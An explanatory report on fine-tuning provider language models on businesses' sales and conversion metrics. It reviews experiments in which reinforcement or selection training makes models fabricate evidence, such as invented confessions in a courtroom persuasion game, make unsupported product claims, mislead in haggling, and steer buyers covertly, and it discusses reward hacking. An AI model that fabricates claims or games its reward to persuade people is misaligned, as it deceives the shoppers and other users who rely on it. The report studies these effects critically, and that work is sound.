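# Provider responsibility when customers fine-tune models on business conversion metrics

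## How a business trains a provider's model on its own metric

A developer such as OpenAI or Amazon first trains a general language model on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller amount of material from one business, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A bank might fine-tune a small model to answer routine questions fast, and a software firm might fine-tune one to write code in its house format. Several AI and cloud companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The business uploads files and picks settings, the seller's computers run the training, and the business receives a private version of the model for its own customers to use.

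Most fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. In a newer method, reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers, a rule supplied by the business scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The rule can check whether a sum is right or estimate whether a shopper will buy. Experiments show that training a model to increase sales can also teach it to make false claims about the product. In such a case, the business wrote the rule and the provider ran the training. How much responsibility each should carry depends largely on what it decided and what it could have known.

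### Who decides what

The *provider* is the company that sells the fine-tuning service. It may also be the model's developer, as OpenAI is when it trains a customer's version of an OpenAI model. A provider that trains another company's model is a *host*. Amazon is both a developer and a host. In August 2026, customers of Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon's cloud division AWS, could apply reinforcement fine-tuning to three models: Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The OpenAI and Alibaba models are *open-weight*, meaning their developers published the weights for anyone to download. The developer of such a model may have no dealings with the businesses that retrain it.

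The *customer* is the business (often called the deployer in laws) that orders the training and deploys the resulting model. The *end user* is the person who talks to the finished model or reads its output, such as a shopper on a website.

The developer determines what the *base model*, the model before the customer's training, can do and how it behaves by default. The provider decides which base models customers may train, and which training methods and kinds of scoring rule they may use. It may also screen the data or test the result, as OpenAI does for 13 categories of harmful content. The customer decides what counts as success and supplies the prompts and the example answers or scoring rule. It also chooses how long to train and which version to release. End users make none of these choices, although the data may come from their past conversations and purchases.

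Providers advertise the freedom to choose the metric. Microsoft told business buyers in a November 2026 post, *From model choice to your durable advantage*, that they stand out by combining models with "your data, your expertise, and your definition of success". OpenAI and AWS each promise "a model optimized for the metric that matters to you" in their own documentation.

### Training on examples and on comparisons

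In *supervised fine-tuning* the customer uploads prompts, each with the answer it wants, and training makes those answers more probable. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

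which is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability. Microsoft advises most customers to start here, since the method suits everything from specialist knowledge to tone of voice.

*Preference tuning* needs two answers to the same prompt and a mark showing which is better. The common version is direct preference optimization, which AliciaFrame (2025), in *June Fine-Tuning Updates*, announced for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on Microsoft's platform. It reduces

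−log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how tightly the method holds the model to its starting point. The preferred answer gains ground on the rejected one. The mark can come from an expert, but it can equally come from a test in which one wording sold more than the other.

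Both methods need someone to supply the answers. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes them instead. The customer samples several, keeps the one that an audience or a scoring rule prefers, and trains the model on it as if it were a supplied example. The training process is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, but the results depend on the audience or rule that chose the answers.

### The reinforcement loop

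Reinforcement fine-tuning makes the choosing part of the training, with the customer's scoring rule as the *grader*, or reward function. Microsoft (2026) shows how the data changes, using a question about the capital of France. A supervised file includes "Paris" as the assistant's reply for the model to imitate, while a reinforcement file ends the conversation at the question and puts "Paris" in a separate field that the grader can use.

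OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, gives the cycle that follows:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt.
2. The grader gives each answer a number.
3. The training algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The process moves to the next prompts and continues until the data run out or the customer stops the job.

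Bedrock performs the third step with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with its siblings. In the usual form of that algorithm, an answer's weight in the update is

(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

so an above-average answer gets a push up and a below-average answer a push down. If every answer in the group has the same score, the weights are all zero and nothing happens. OpenAI tells customers to test for this beforehand: a base model that always fails a task, or always succeeds, gives the method no differences to reinforce.

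A second term can penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour. In SageMaker AI, another Amazon training service, the customer sets the strength of that penalty. AWS's *RFT* gives the range as 0 to 0.1, so a customer can turn the penalty off. *RFT* also allows between 1 and 32 answers per prompt.

The grader also affects which versions of the model OpenAI keeps. OpenAI saves a copy at intervals, scores each one on prompts held back from training, and keeps the three with the highest average reward. A customer who picks one of those three is choosing among the copies that did best on its own metric.

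The simplest graders compare the answer with a reference text. Others run the customer's own code or send the answer to a second language model with instructions for judging it. A customer can combine graders with a formula. OpenAI's demonstration trains a model to answer questions about a fictional firm's security policy. Half of the score comes from a judging model whose instructions include the whole policy and tell it to give zero to answers that invent policy details. Accuracy counts in that example because the person who wrote the grader included a test for it, and training would run just as smoothly without one.

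A business can do this without a large budget or much data. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred prompts, and AWS suggests 100 to 200. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, Microsoft pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000, and the customer may then resume it without a further limit.

### A shop's chat logs as training material

A hypothetical online shop that sells running shoes has logs of 40,000 conversations between shoppers and its chat assistant. It knows that 1,200 of them, or 3 per cent, ended in a purchase.

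The shop's easiest option is supervised fine-tuning. It keeps the 1,200 successful conversations, formats each as a prompt with the assistant's reply, and uploads them as a file. The model then learns to imitate what the assistant tended to write when people bought. Some of that will be good advice, but some may be exaggeration that happened to come before a sale. Anyone at the provider who looked through the file would see what looked like ordinary sales conversations.

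The other option is a grader that predicts purchases. The shop fits a statistical model to all 40,000 conversations and uses it to estimate the chance that a new reply leads to a sale. Microsoft runs customers' Python graders with up to 256 kilobytes of code and supplies scikit-learn, a standard library for fitting predictive models, so a small purchase predictor could fit within its limits. On Bedrock, the shop could put its code in Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, and draw its training prompts from logs of earlier calls to the model. A shop without a statistician could instead instruct a judging model to rate how likely the shopper is to buy.

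Suppose a shopper asks whether a shoe will grip on wet rock. The model writes four answers, and the predictor estimates their chances of a sale at 2, 3, 3 and 8 per cent. The average is 4 per cent and the standard deviation about 2.3 percentage points, so the formula gives the answers weights of −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71. Training pushes the model strongly towards the fourth answer, even though the predictor estimates that it would fail to make a sale 92 times in 100. The push would be just as strong if that answer earned its score by promising grip the shoe does not have. The predictor works from the text of the conversation and has no access to the shoe's specifications unless the shop adds them to the data and writes a test that uses them.

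Real sales are hard to use as the reward, partly because shoppers may take days to decide. AWS advises customers to write reward functions that finish in seconds, and Microsoft stops a Python grader after two minutes and gives it no network connection. Training also requires several answers to the same prompt, but a real shopper reads only one.

Sales are also a noisy signal. Suppose the shop found eight similar shoppers for each prompt and showed each of them a different answer. If 3 per cent of conversations end in a sale, nobody would buy in 78 per cent of those groups, so all eight answers would score zero and the update would have no basis for favouring any of them. The shop would need roughly 53,000 shoppers for each wording to establish that one sells to 3.3 per cent of shoppers and another to 3.0 per cent, at the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance and 80 per cent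 power). A predictor avoids the wait and gives every answer a graded score, which OpenAI recommends over a simple pass or fail.

Another substitute is a simulated customer. Adaptive ML, which trains specialised models for large enterprises, uses one when a client has no suitable system to train in. In the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, its co-founder Cappelli (2026) described having a second language model play the customer. This model is given transcripts of real calls, or trained on them, so that it imitates how callers repeat themselves and lose their tempers. The grader scores the whole conversation. The firm changes its method as a client's product gathers real feedback. It uses 10 or 20 early reactions to improve the instructions of a judging model. Once there are thousands, it can train a separate reward model, which then scores answers in further training.

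Live signals are more practical where reactions are instant and plentiful. A questioner at Cappelli's talk cited Cursor, a code editor that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. According to the questioner, the company constantly updates its model based on whether people accept the suggestions. Accepting a suggestion takes about a second, while buying running shoes is a much slower and less frequent decision.

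Each substitute has faults that the model will learn to exploit. A purchase predictor gives high scores to whatever accompanied sales in the old logs, whether or not it caused them. A simulated customer is another language model, and it gives high scores to whatever persuades it. Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns high scores without doing what the grader's author wanted, and both OpenAI and Microsoft warn customers about it. Microsoft advises customers to watch for scores that rise while the visible quality of the answers falls. This is harder to spot in sales conversations than in arithmetic, because a reply that oversells may read as a very good one.

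### What the guides recommend

Selling shoes is a poor use of reinforcement fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's advice. In *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, OpenAI asks for tasks with verifiable answers and tells customers to rewrite a task if two careful people often disagree about the solution. Its examples from early users involve writing code that must pass tests, extracting facts from messy text, and applying complicated rules, and they include medical billing codes and tax analysis. Microsoft's list is similar and excludes style and tone. Two careful shop assistants could easily disagree about the best reply to a hesitant shopper, and whether the shopper buys depends on much besides the reply.

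AWS offers reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock for subjective work too, including creative writing, and for cases where "performance metrics" can verify success. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) also lists chatbot conversations as a use.

These recommendations are about what will train well. OpenAI wants experts to agree because an ambiguous task gives a poor training signal. A purchase predictor avoids that problem by returning a definite number every time, so a customer can disregard the advice and still get a model that scores better on its metric.

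### The market in December 2026

OpenAI did much to create this market and is now leaving it. It opened self-service fine-tuning in August 2023, and reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned before. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

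Models that customers have already trained keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI's November 2026 timetable set 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and the models customers had trained from them. A business that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day would have its model for eight days. Reinforcement fine-tuning was due to end earlier. The only model OpenAI's guide listed for it in June 2026 was o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and *Deprecations* set that model's shutdown for 23 October 2026.

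o4-mini remains available on Microsoft's Foundry platform, which hosts OpenAI's models alongside others. Under Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule, existing customers can keep training the model until at least 16 April 2027 and can run their trained versions until October 2027. New customers had until 16 October 2026. In May 2026 Microsoft also opened OpenAI's larger GPT-5 to reinforcement fine-tuning, by invitation only. Demand for the older methods has lasted too. When Microsoft extended training for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reported that "hundreds of customers" had used fine-tuned versions of them on Foundry. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists training among the areas updated in November 2026.

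| Service | Base models for reinforcement fine-tuning | Forms the customer's grader can take |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini, with shutdown set for 23 October 2026 | Text comparison, Python code, judging model |
| Microsoft Foundry (June 2026) | o4-mini; GPT-5 by invitation | Text comparison, Python code, judging model; a call to the customer's own server, in private preview |
| Amazon Bedrock (August 2026) | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Code in Lambda, judging model |
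| Adaptive ML (2026) | Open-weight models such as Gemma, Mistral and Qwen | Code checks, business outcomes, judging model, trained reward model |

AWS began offering the method in December 2025, when Bedrock supported it only for Nova 2 Lite. Microsoft already let customers fine-tune open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. It widened its range at about the same time, listing four open-weight models for supervised fine-tuning, in preview, in the new version of Foundry: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. Google, Fireworks AI, Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab were also selling fine-tuning by the end of 2025. Thinking Machines Lab launched its service, Tinker, that October. Tinker's customers write the training loop themselves and the company supplies the computers, so the provider decides even less than it does on Bedrock.

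OpenAI's departure moves some of this work from the company that built the model to companies that host it. A host controls the training service and can refuse a job, but it may know far less than the developer about why the base model behaves as it does. A customer who dislikes every host's terms can download an open-weight model and train it on rented machines without using a fine-tuning service.

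### How many customers train on business outcomes

There is little public, first-hand evidence. The clearest statement is from Cappelli, who told his audience that the reward in such training can be "any business outcome, any KPIs" (key performance indicators, the figures a firm uses to judge its performance). His example was CCS, a medical-supply company with an automated telephone line. CCS wants to raise its containment rate, the share of calls the model completes without passing them to a person. Cappelli said training can directly maximise that percentage, but he gave no figures for the effect.

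Containment is an awkward business metric to train on. Cappelli mentioned that people who call a medical supplier are sometimes in a panic, and that the right response may be to hand them to a human or call the emergency services. A reward for containment alone would count that handover as a failure. He did not explain how the grader balances containment against the caller's needs. Containment saves a company money on calls, but this case is not evidence that anyone trains a model on purchases.

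Providers' published success stories concern other gains. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (AliciaFrame, 2025) reports that Docusign, the electronic-signature company, more than halved its cost per document and doubled its processing speed. Decagon, which builds customer-service agents, credited fine-tuning with faster and more accurate answers. A banking assistant at Discovery Bank cut its reply time from five or six seconds to two seconds or less. CoStar fine-tuned a small model for search on its property site, Homes.com. More engaging answers there would presumably be worth money, but the benefits the post lists are cost, speed and accuracy.

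Firms have reasons not to disclose that they reward a model for sales. The grader may be a trade secret, and admitting that an assistant was trained to make people buy would be bad publicity. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence about how common the practice is. The providers' documentation does show that in 2026 a business with chat logs, purchase records and a few thousand dollars could have set up such training on a major commercial platform, using a grader it controlled.

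## How rewarding sales and persuasion leads to false claims

If a shop's grader scores sales pitches only by whether the customer buys, an honest sale and a dishonest one earn the same reward. Training then reinforces a false claim that sells slightly better than the truth, as it would any other effective tactic, even if nobody at the shop intends this. How common such claims become depends on how much better they sell, how often the base model already makes them, and how tightly the training holds the model to its starting behaviour.

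### How a small advantage grows

Reinforcement fine-tuning with a drift penalty balances a high average reward against a small departure from the base model. It looks for the probabilities p that maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log[p(y) ÷ p₀(y)]

Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, p₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing it, and β is the price of drifting. Both averages run over the new model's answers. The average that β multiplies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. At the best balance, shifting a little probability from one answer to another no longer helps. That is so only when r(y) − β log[p(y) ÷ p₀(y)] has the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

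p(y) = p₀(y) × exp[r(y) ÷ β] ÷ Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward ÷ β). Truth affects the result only if the reward reflects it.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the base model's pitches for the shop's running shoes contain a false claim, and that these pitches convert 6 shoppers in 100 while honest ones convert 5. If the reward is the number of sales per 100 shoppers, the reward for a false pitch is higher by 1, and training multiplies the odds of a false pitch, which start at 2 to 98, by exp(1 ÷ β).

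| β | Odds of a false pitch multiply by | False share of pitches | Sales per 100 shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 2% | 5.02 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 5.13 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 53% | 5.53 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.8% | 6.00 |

At a β of 0.5, sales rise by about 2 per cent while false pitches become more than six times as common. A manager who watched only the conversion rate would see the modest gain in sales but miss the increase in false pitches.

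These figures illustrate the direction of the effect and don't predict the result of a real training job. They describe the end point of training, and a short run stops before reaching it. The effect of β also depends on the units of the reward. If the shop scored each pitch by its probability of a sale (0.05 or 0.06), it would need a β of 0.005 to get the 13 per cent. On Bedrock, where the algorithm divides by the spread of scores in each group, a gap of one percentage point can affect training as strongly as a gap of fifty.

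Training can also make false pitches rarer. If they converted only 4 shoppers in 100, training at a β of 0.5 would cut their share from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A grader that checks claims against the product's specifications has the same effect, since invented details then lose points. Only experiments, not the formula, can show whether false claims score better with the audience that supplies the reward.

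A single round of rejection fine-tuning applies much less pressure. Suppose 2 per cent of pitches are false, and the shop samples two at a time and keeps the one an audience prefers. If the audience always chose a false pitch over an honest one, the false share of the training examples would rise to just under 4 per cent. If it did so 55 per cent of the time, the share would rise to 2.2 per cent.

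### Sales pitches for simulated shoppers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran this kind of selection on 1,024 product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category. They had a language model write two one-paragraph pitches for each, with instructions to encourage a purchase "while staying true to the provided description". Twenty simulated shoppers read both pitches and each picked one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the shoppers, working from short biographies, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

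The experiment used two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion weights. In rejection fine-tuning, a model trained on the pitches that most shoppers preferred and on the reasoning it had generated before each one. A method that El and Zou call text feedback did the same, but also trained the model to predict what every shopper had thought of the two pitches.

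El and Zou then compared each trained model with its base model on 1,024 other products. Each simulated shopper had to buy one of the two models' versions, so "sales" means the share of contests the trained model won. To measure misrepresentation, they showed GPT-4o each product description and pitch and asked, in language adapted from American consumer law, whether the pitch encouraged, justified or played down unfair or deceptive conduct.

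The abstract of "Moloch's Bargain" reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, after which Llama won 56.3 per cent of its contests and its rate of misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent rise followed text feedback, after which Llama won 55.9 per cent. That rise is also relative to a small base, since the share of Llama's pitches that GPT-4o flagged went from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more pitches in every thousand.

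El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with shoppers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town.

| Simulated shoppers | Model and method | Contests won against the base model | Pitches flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
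| Biographies | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.44% → 2.70% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% → 3.58% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 1.17% → 1.27% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% → 1.23% |

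Misrepresentation rises in all eight rows, which is some evidence of a real effect, although the rows are not independent because they share two base models and one judge. Most of the individual rises are no larger than the noise. That noise shows in Qwen's starting rate, which is 0.91 per cent in one half of the table and 1.17 per cent in the other, even though the choice of shoppers cannot affect a model before it has trained on their choices.

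El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times on each model. The best-known figure, a 14 per cent rise in flagged pitches for Llama after text feedback with the biographical shoppers, is fragile because it comes entirely from one run. GPT-4o flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the 1,024 pitches from the untrained model, and 28, 26 and 26 after training. The strongest sales result is for Llama with text feedback and demographic shoppers, where every run on the trained model flagged more pitches than any run on the base model. Qwen's rise in flagged pitches after rejection fine-tuning with biographical shoppers was just as consistent, but that training barely helped it sell, and it won only 50.1 per cent of its contests.

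In a hand check of only 20 sales pitches, GPT-4o, the judge, caught eight of the ten misleading ones and wrongly flagged none of the ten clean ones. Ten clean pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 per cent, which is about as high as the entire measured rate of misrepresentation.

In one of El and Zou's examples, the base model's pitch for a Garmin watch case made no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description does not mention. The case may well be silicone, but the model had no basis for the claim, and a shopper with an allergy or a warranty dispute might rely on it.

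### Campaign speeches and social media posts

The same procedure gave more mixed results outside sales. With the biographical audience, the share of campaign statements containing figures absent from the candidate's biography rose from 5.70 to as much as 7.23 per cent for Qwen and from 5.08 to 6.41 per cent for Llama. Populist language rose from 26.7 to 30.0 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to as much as 25.0 per cent for Llama. In the abstract, El and Zou again combine different runs, reporting Llama's gain in votes alongside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

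Among Qwen's posts about news stories, the share with invented figures rose from 1.66 to 3.97 per cent after rejection fine-tuning and to 4.79 per cent after text feedback. Choosing between two posts can at most double how often a fault appears in the training examples. The share more than doubled after rejection fine-tuning, which suggests that Qwen also picked up a broader habit, perhaps of quoting numbers. Llama's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent after text feedback, even though its posts became more popular. The share of posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose slightly for both models but stayed below 2 per cent.

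With the demographic audience, invented campaign figures did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Only populism and misrepresentation in sales rose on average with both audiences and for both models. These uneven results fit the formula, since training does not push a model to invent more figures when the audience does not reward them.

### A prosecutor trained to convince a juror

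Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect using sustained reinforcement fine-tuning instead of one round of selection. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they built a persuasion game from 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of the evidence. Another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and stated a probability of guilt after each of three exchanges. The fixed list made fabrication fairly easy to count, because any witness, document, object or number in the argument that was not on the list could be treated as fabricated.

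The prosecutor was rewarded for raising the juror's stated probability of guilt, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Its instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present." Training also penalized drift from the original model, but only weakly, with a coefficient of 0.01. By the formula, if a fabrication raised the juror's probability by 0.1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty would multiply the odds of that fabrication by about 22,000.

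Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. Against a stubborn juror, who started at a 10 per cent probability of guilt, the average increase in that probability rose from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabricated claim, compared with 73 per cent of games for a model trained against a juror who started undecided.

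In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained 4B model first argued from the real evidence and moved the juror to 45 per cent. It then cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, with times to the minute. Neither was on the evidence list, and the trial took place no later than 1913. In a forgery case, the 8B model invented three numbered exhibits, including a recorded confession under oath.

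After the courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two tests outside that training, and the 8B model's number of fabrications more than doubled. In one test, the model played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, using five features such as a garage or a quiet street. In the other, it played a nutritionist advising a patient on how to have more energy. The house test is more worrying for a business because it involves selling, and the model had not been rewarded for selling anything.

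Wei and colleagues compared the success of 42 tactics across 8,800 games, adjusting for the difficulty of each case and for the model and instructions used. False information, distortion of real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final probability of guilt. Logical argument also had a positive association, but the reward did not favor honest methods over dishonest ones. These correlations do not prove that the fabrications themselves changed the juror's answer.

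The juror was also unusually easy to fool. Its instructions stated that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence revealed was "always true". A juror who accepts that has no reason to question a surveillance video. Shoppers often cannot check a claim either, but many have read reviews, owned similar products or learned to be skeptical of advertising.

### Whether the model can recognise its own inventions

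Wei and colleagues tried to find out whether the model's false claims were lies or mistakes. They extracted 100 fabricated claims from the model before training, 100 halfway through and 100 at the end. They then asked each version of the model whether the claims were true, with the evidence list in view. In one test they asked the question on its own, and in the other they asked it in the middle of the trial, while the model was still playing the prosecutor.

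Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, as one would expect of claims such as surveillance footage in an old court case. But training also made the model worse at spotting fabrications. Given the same set of claims, later versions of the model accepted more of them as true than earlier versions did. All versions did worse when playing the prosecutor.

So at least some of the false claims were mistakes rather than deliberate deception. The difference matters little to a shopper, but it affects how a business might look for false claims. If a company asks its sales model to check its own pitches, the sales training may have made the model worse at spotting errors.

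Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model that played the juror, also counted the fabrications. Doctoral students reviewed its judgments on 30 games and agreed with 95 per cent of them. Those games came from untrained models and models whose reward included a penalty for misconduct, not from the models whose fabrications had multiplied. An invented confession is hard to mistake for anything else, so errors by the judge are very unlikely to explain the increase, though the exact count could be wrong. Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern, even when its instructions listed each forbidden tactic.

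### Profit as the only reward

*Used Car Salesbots?*, by a separate group (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), reports a related effect with money as the reward. Two models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in one role against an untrained copy of itself. Its reward was its share of the gap between the two limits, or nothing if the deal fell through.

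Training as a seller raised the agreed price by 35 or 47 per cent of that gap, depending on the algorithm. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have been better off walking away. GPT-5.2 rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the model's own interest). Training as a seller lowered the score by up to 0.72 points and training as a buyer lowered it by 0.35, despite a drift penalty. Honesty also fell when the researchers moved to goods in three higher price ranges, and scores from a second judge, GLM 5.2, showed the same result.

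The scores cover only what a model said about its own price limit, not whether it misrepresented a product, and many people regard some bluffing about price limits as part of haggling. It is also unclear whether misleading messages produced the higher prices. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues let the two sides exchange only offers, the trained seller kept its price advantage in the deals it made but closed far fewer of them (2.5 per cent instead of 63 per cent in one condition).

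Models that had not been trained with a profit reward also misled the other side. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three others all averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on the honesty scale when they knew both limits and the other side did not. A reward for profit can therefore reinforce misleading behavior that the base model already shows.

### Larger models

Most of the models in these experiments have between 4 and 14 billion weights, which is small for 2026. Some of the models that businesses can train are not far larger, since Bedrock's open-weight options for reinforcement fine-tuning have roughly 20 and 32 billion. Still, a more capable model might find honest arguments that a small one misses, or it might fabricate more plausible claims.

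Training on sales works at the larger size. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to sell several products to several buyers. In a market unlike those it had trained on, the model earned a higher reward than GPT-5.4 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. It closed deals on about the same share of items as before training (46.4 per cent, against 46.8), but captured nearly twice the share of the available surplus. It also broke the rules less often (1.3 per cent of cases, down from 23.3). The comparison measured payoffs and rule-breaking but not whether what the seller told buyers was true.

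El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini for sales through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which turned down their job for the election task. With the biographical shoppers, the model won 58.1 per cent of contests after rejection fine-tuning, a bigger gain than either open-weight model made. GPT-4o-mini also played the shoppers, so it may simply have learned to write in a style it already favoured. El and Zou report no misrepresentation rates for this model.

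### Tests on real people

Simulated audiences are the weakest part of these experiments, because false claims become more common only if they persuade the audience. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may punish a fabrication. They partly tested this by showing people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the base version of Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), people said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The gain with simulated shoppers was almost the same.

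The result is probably less certain than its reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. That calculation treats all 925 answers as independent, but they came from 38 people, each judging about 25 products. Participants also only stated a preference and spent no money. Because only a few per cent of pitches were flagged as misleading, most of the 49 pairs probably contained no false claim. The test shows that training on simulated shoppers can produce copy that people prefer, but not whether they prefer the false parts.

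*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment that bears on that question, though it concerns politics rather than shopping. In it, 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about political issues, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model that predicts how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chat model generated at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This leaves the chat model's weights unchanged, but it favours persuasive replies much as reinforcement fine-tuning would.

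On two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The drop in accuracy is small, but it was measured in live conversations with people, and the larger model is fifty times the size of those in the sales experiments. On commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the selection increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average.

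When Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion did not measurably change. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that imitating persuasive text did increase persuasion, by 0.30 standard deviations in a study of 835 Americans. A further stage of preference tuning added nothing. The baseline was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on conspiracy websites, and the study measured attitude change rather than accuracy. It is unsettled which method persuades best, but supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations does not necessarily make a model less truthful.

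In the British data, accuracy may also have fallen because the most persuasive replies were packed with checkable claims, and the methods that increased the number of claims tended to make them less reliable. The false claims did not seem to persuade people because they were false. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, conversations averaged 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

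This differs from the courtroom game, where fabrication was associated with a higher probability of guilt. The juror was instructed to believe the evidence, while the British participants could doubt what they read. If real shoppers resemble the British participants, a sales reward would still make false claims more common, because pitches with many specific details sell, and a model that runs out of true details makes up more. The silicone watch case fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a business could remove many false claims without losing sales, since the false claims are not what persuades people to buy.

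The closest evidence on behaviour in an actual shop comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a real book to keep. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. When a chat assistant was instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent did. The experiment used five leading commercial or open-weight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant difference between them. The models were following instructions and had not been trained on sales, and the experiment studied steering rather than false claims.

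The experiment by Salvi and colleagues does show how little buyers may resist. Only 22.3 per cent of the people the assistant openly steered reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intent, 14.6 per cent noticed and 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and between 61 and 70 per cent did, depending on the condition. People the assistant had persuaded were no more likely to do so than people who had used the search page. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. A shop that trained on purchases would have recorded every sponsored choice as a success. Subtracting returns would have lowered the count, but by about the same proportion for the search page as for the assistant.

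## What rewarding clicks, retention and approval does to a model

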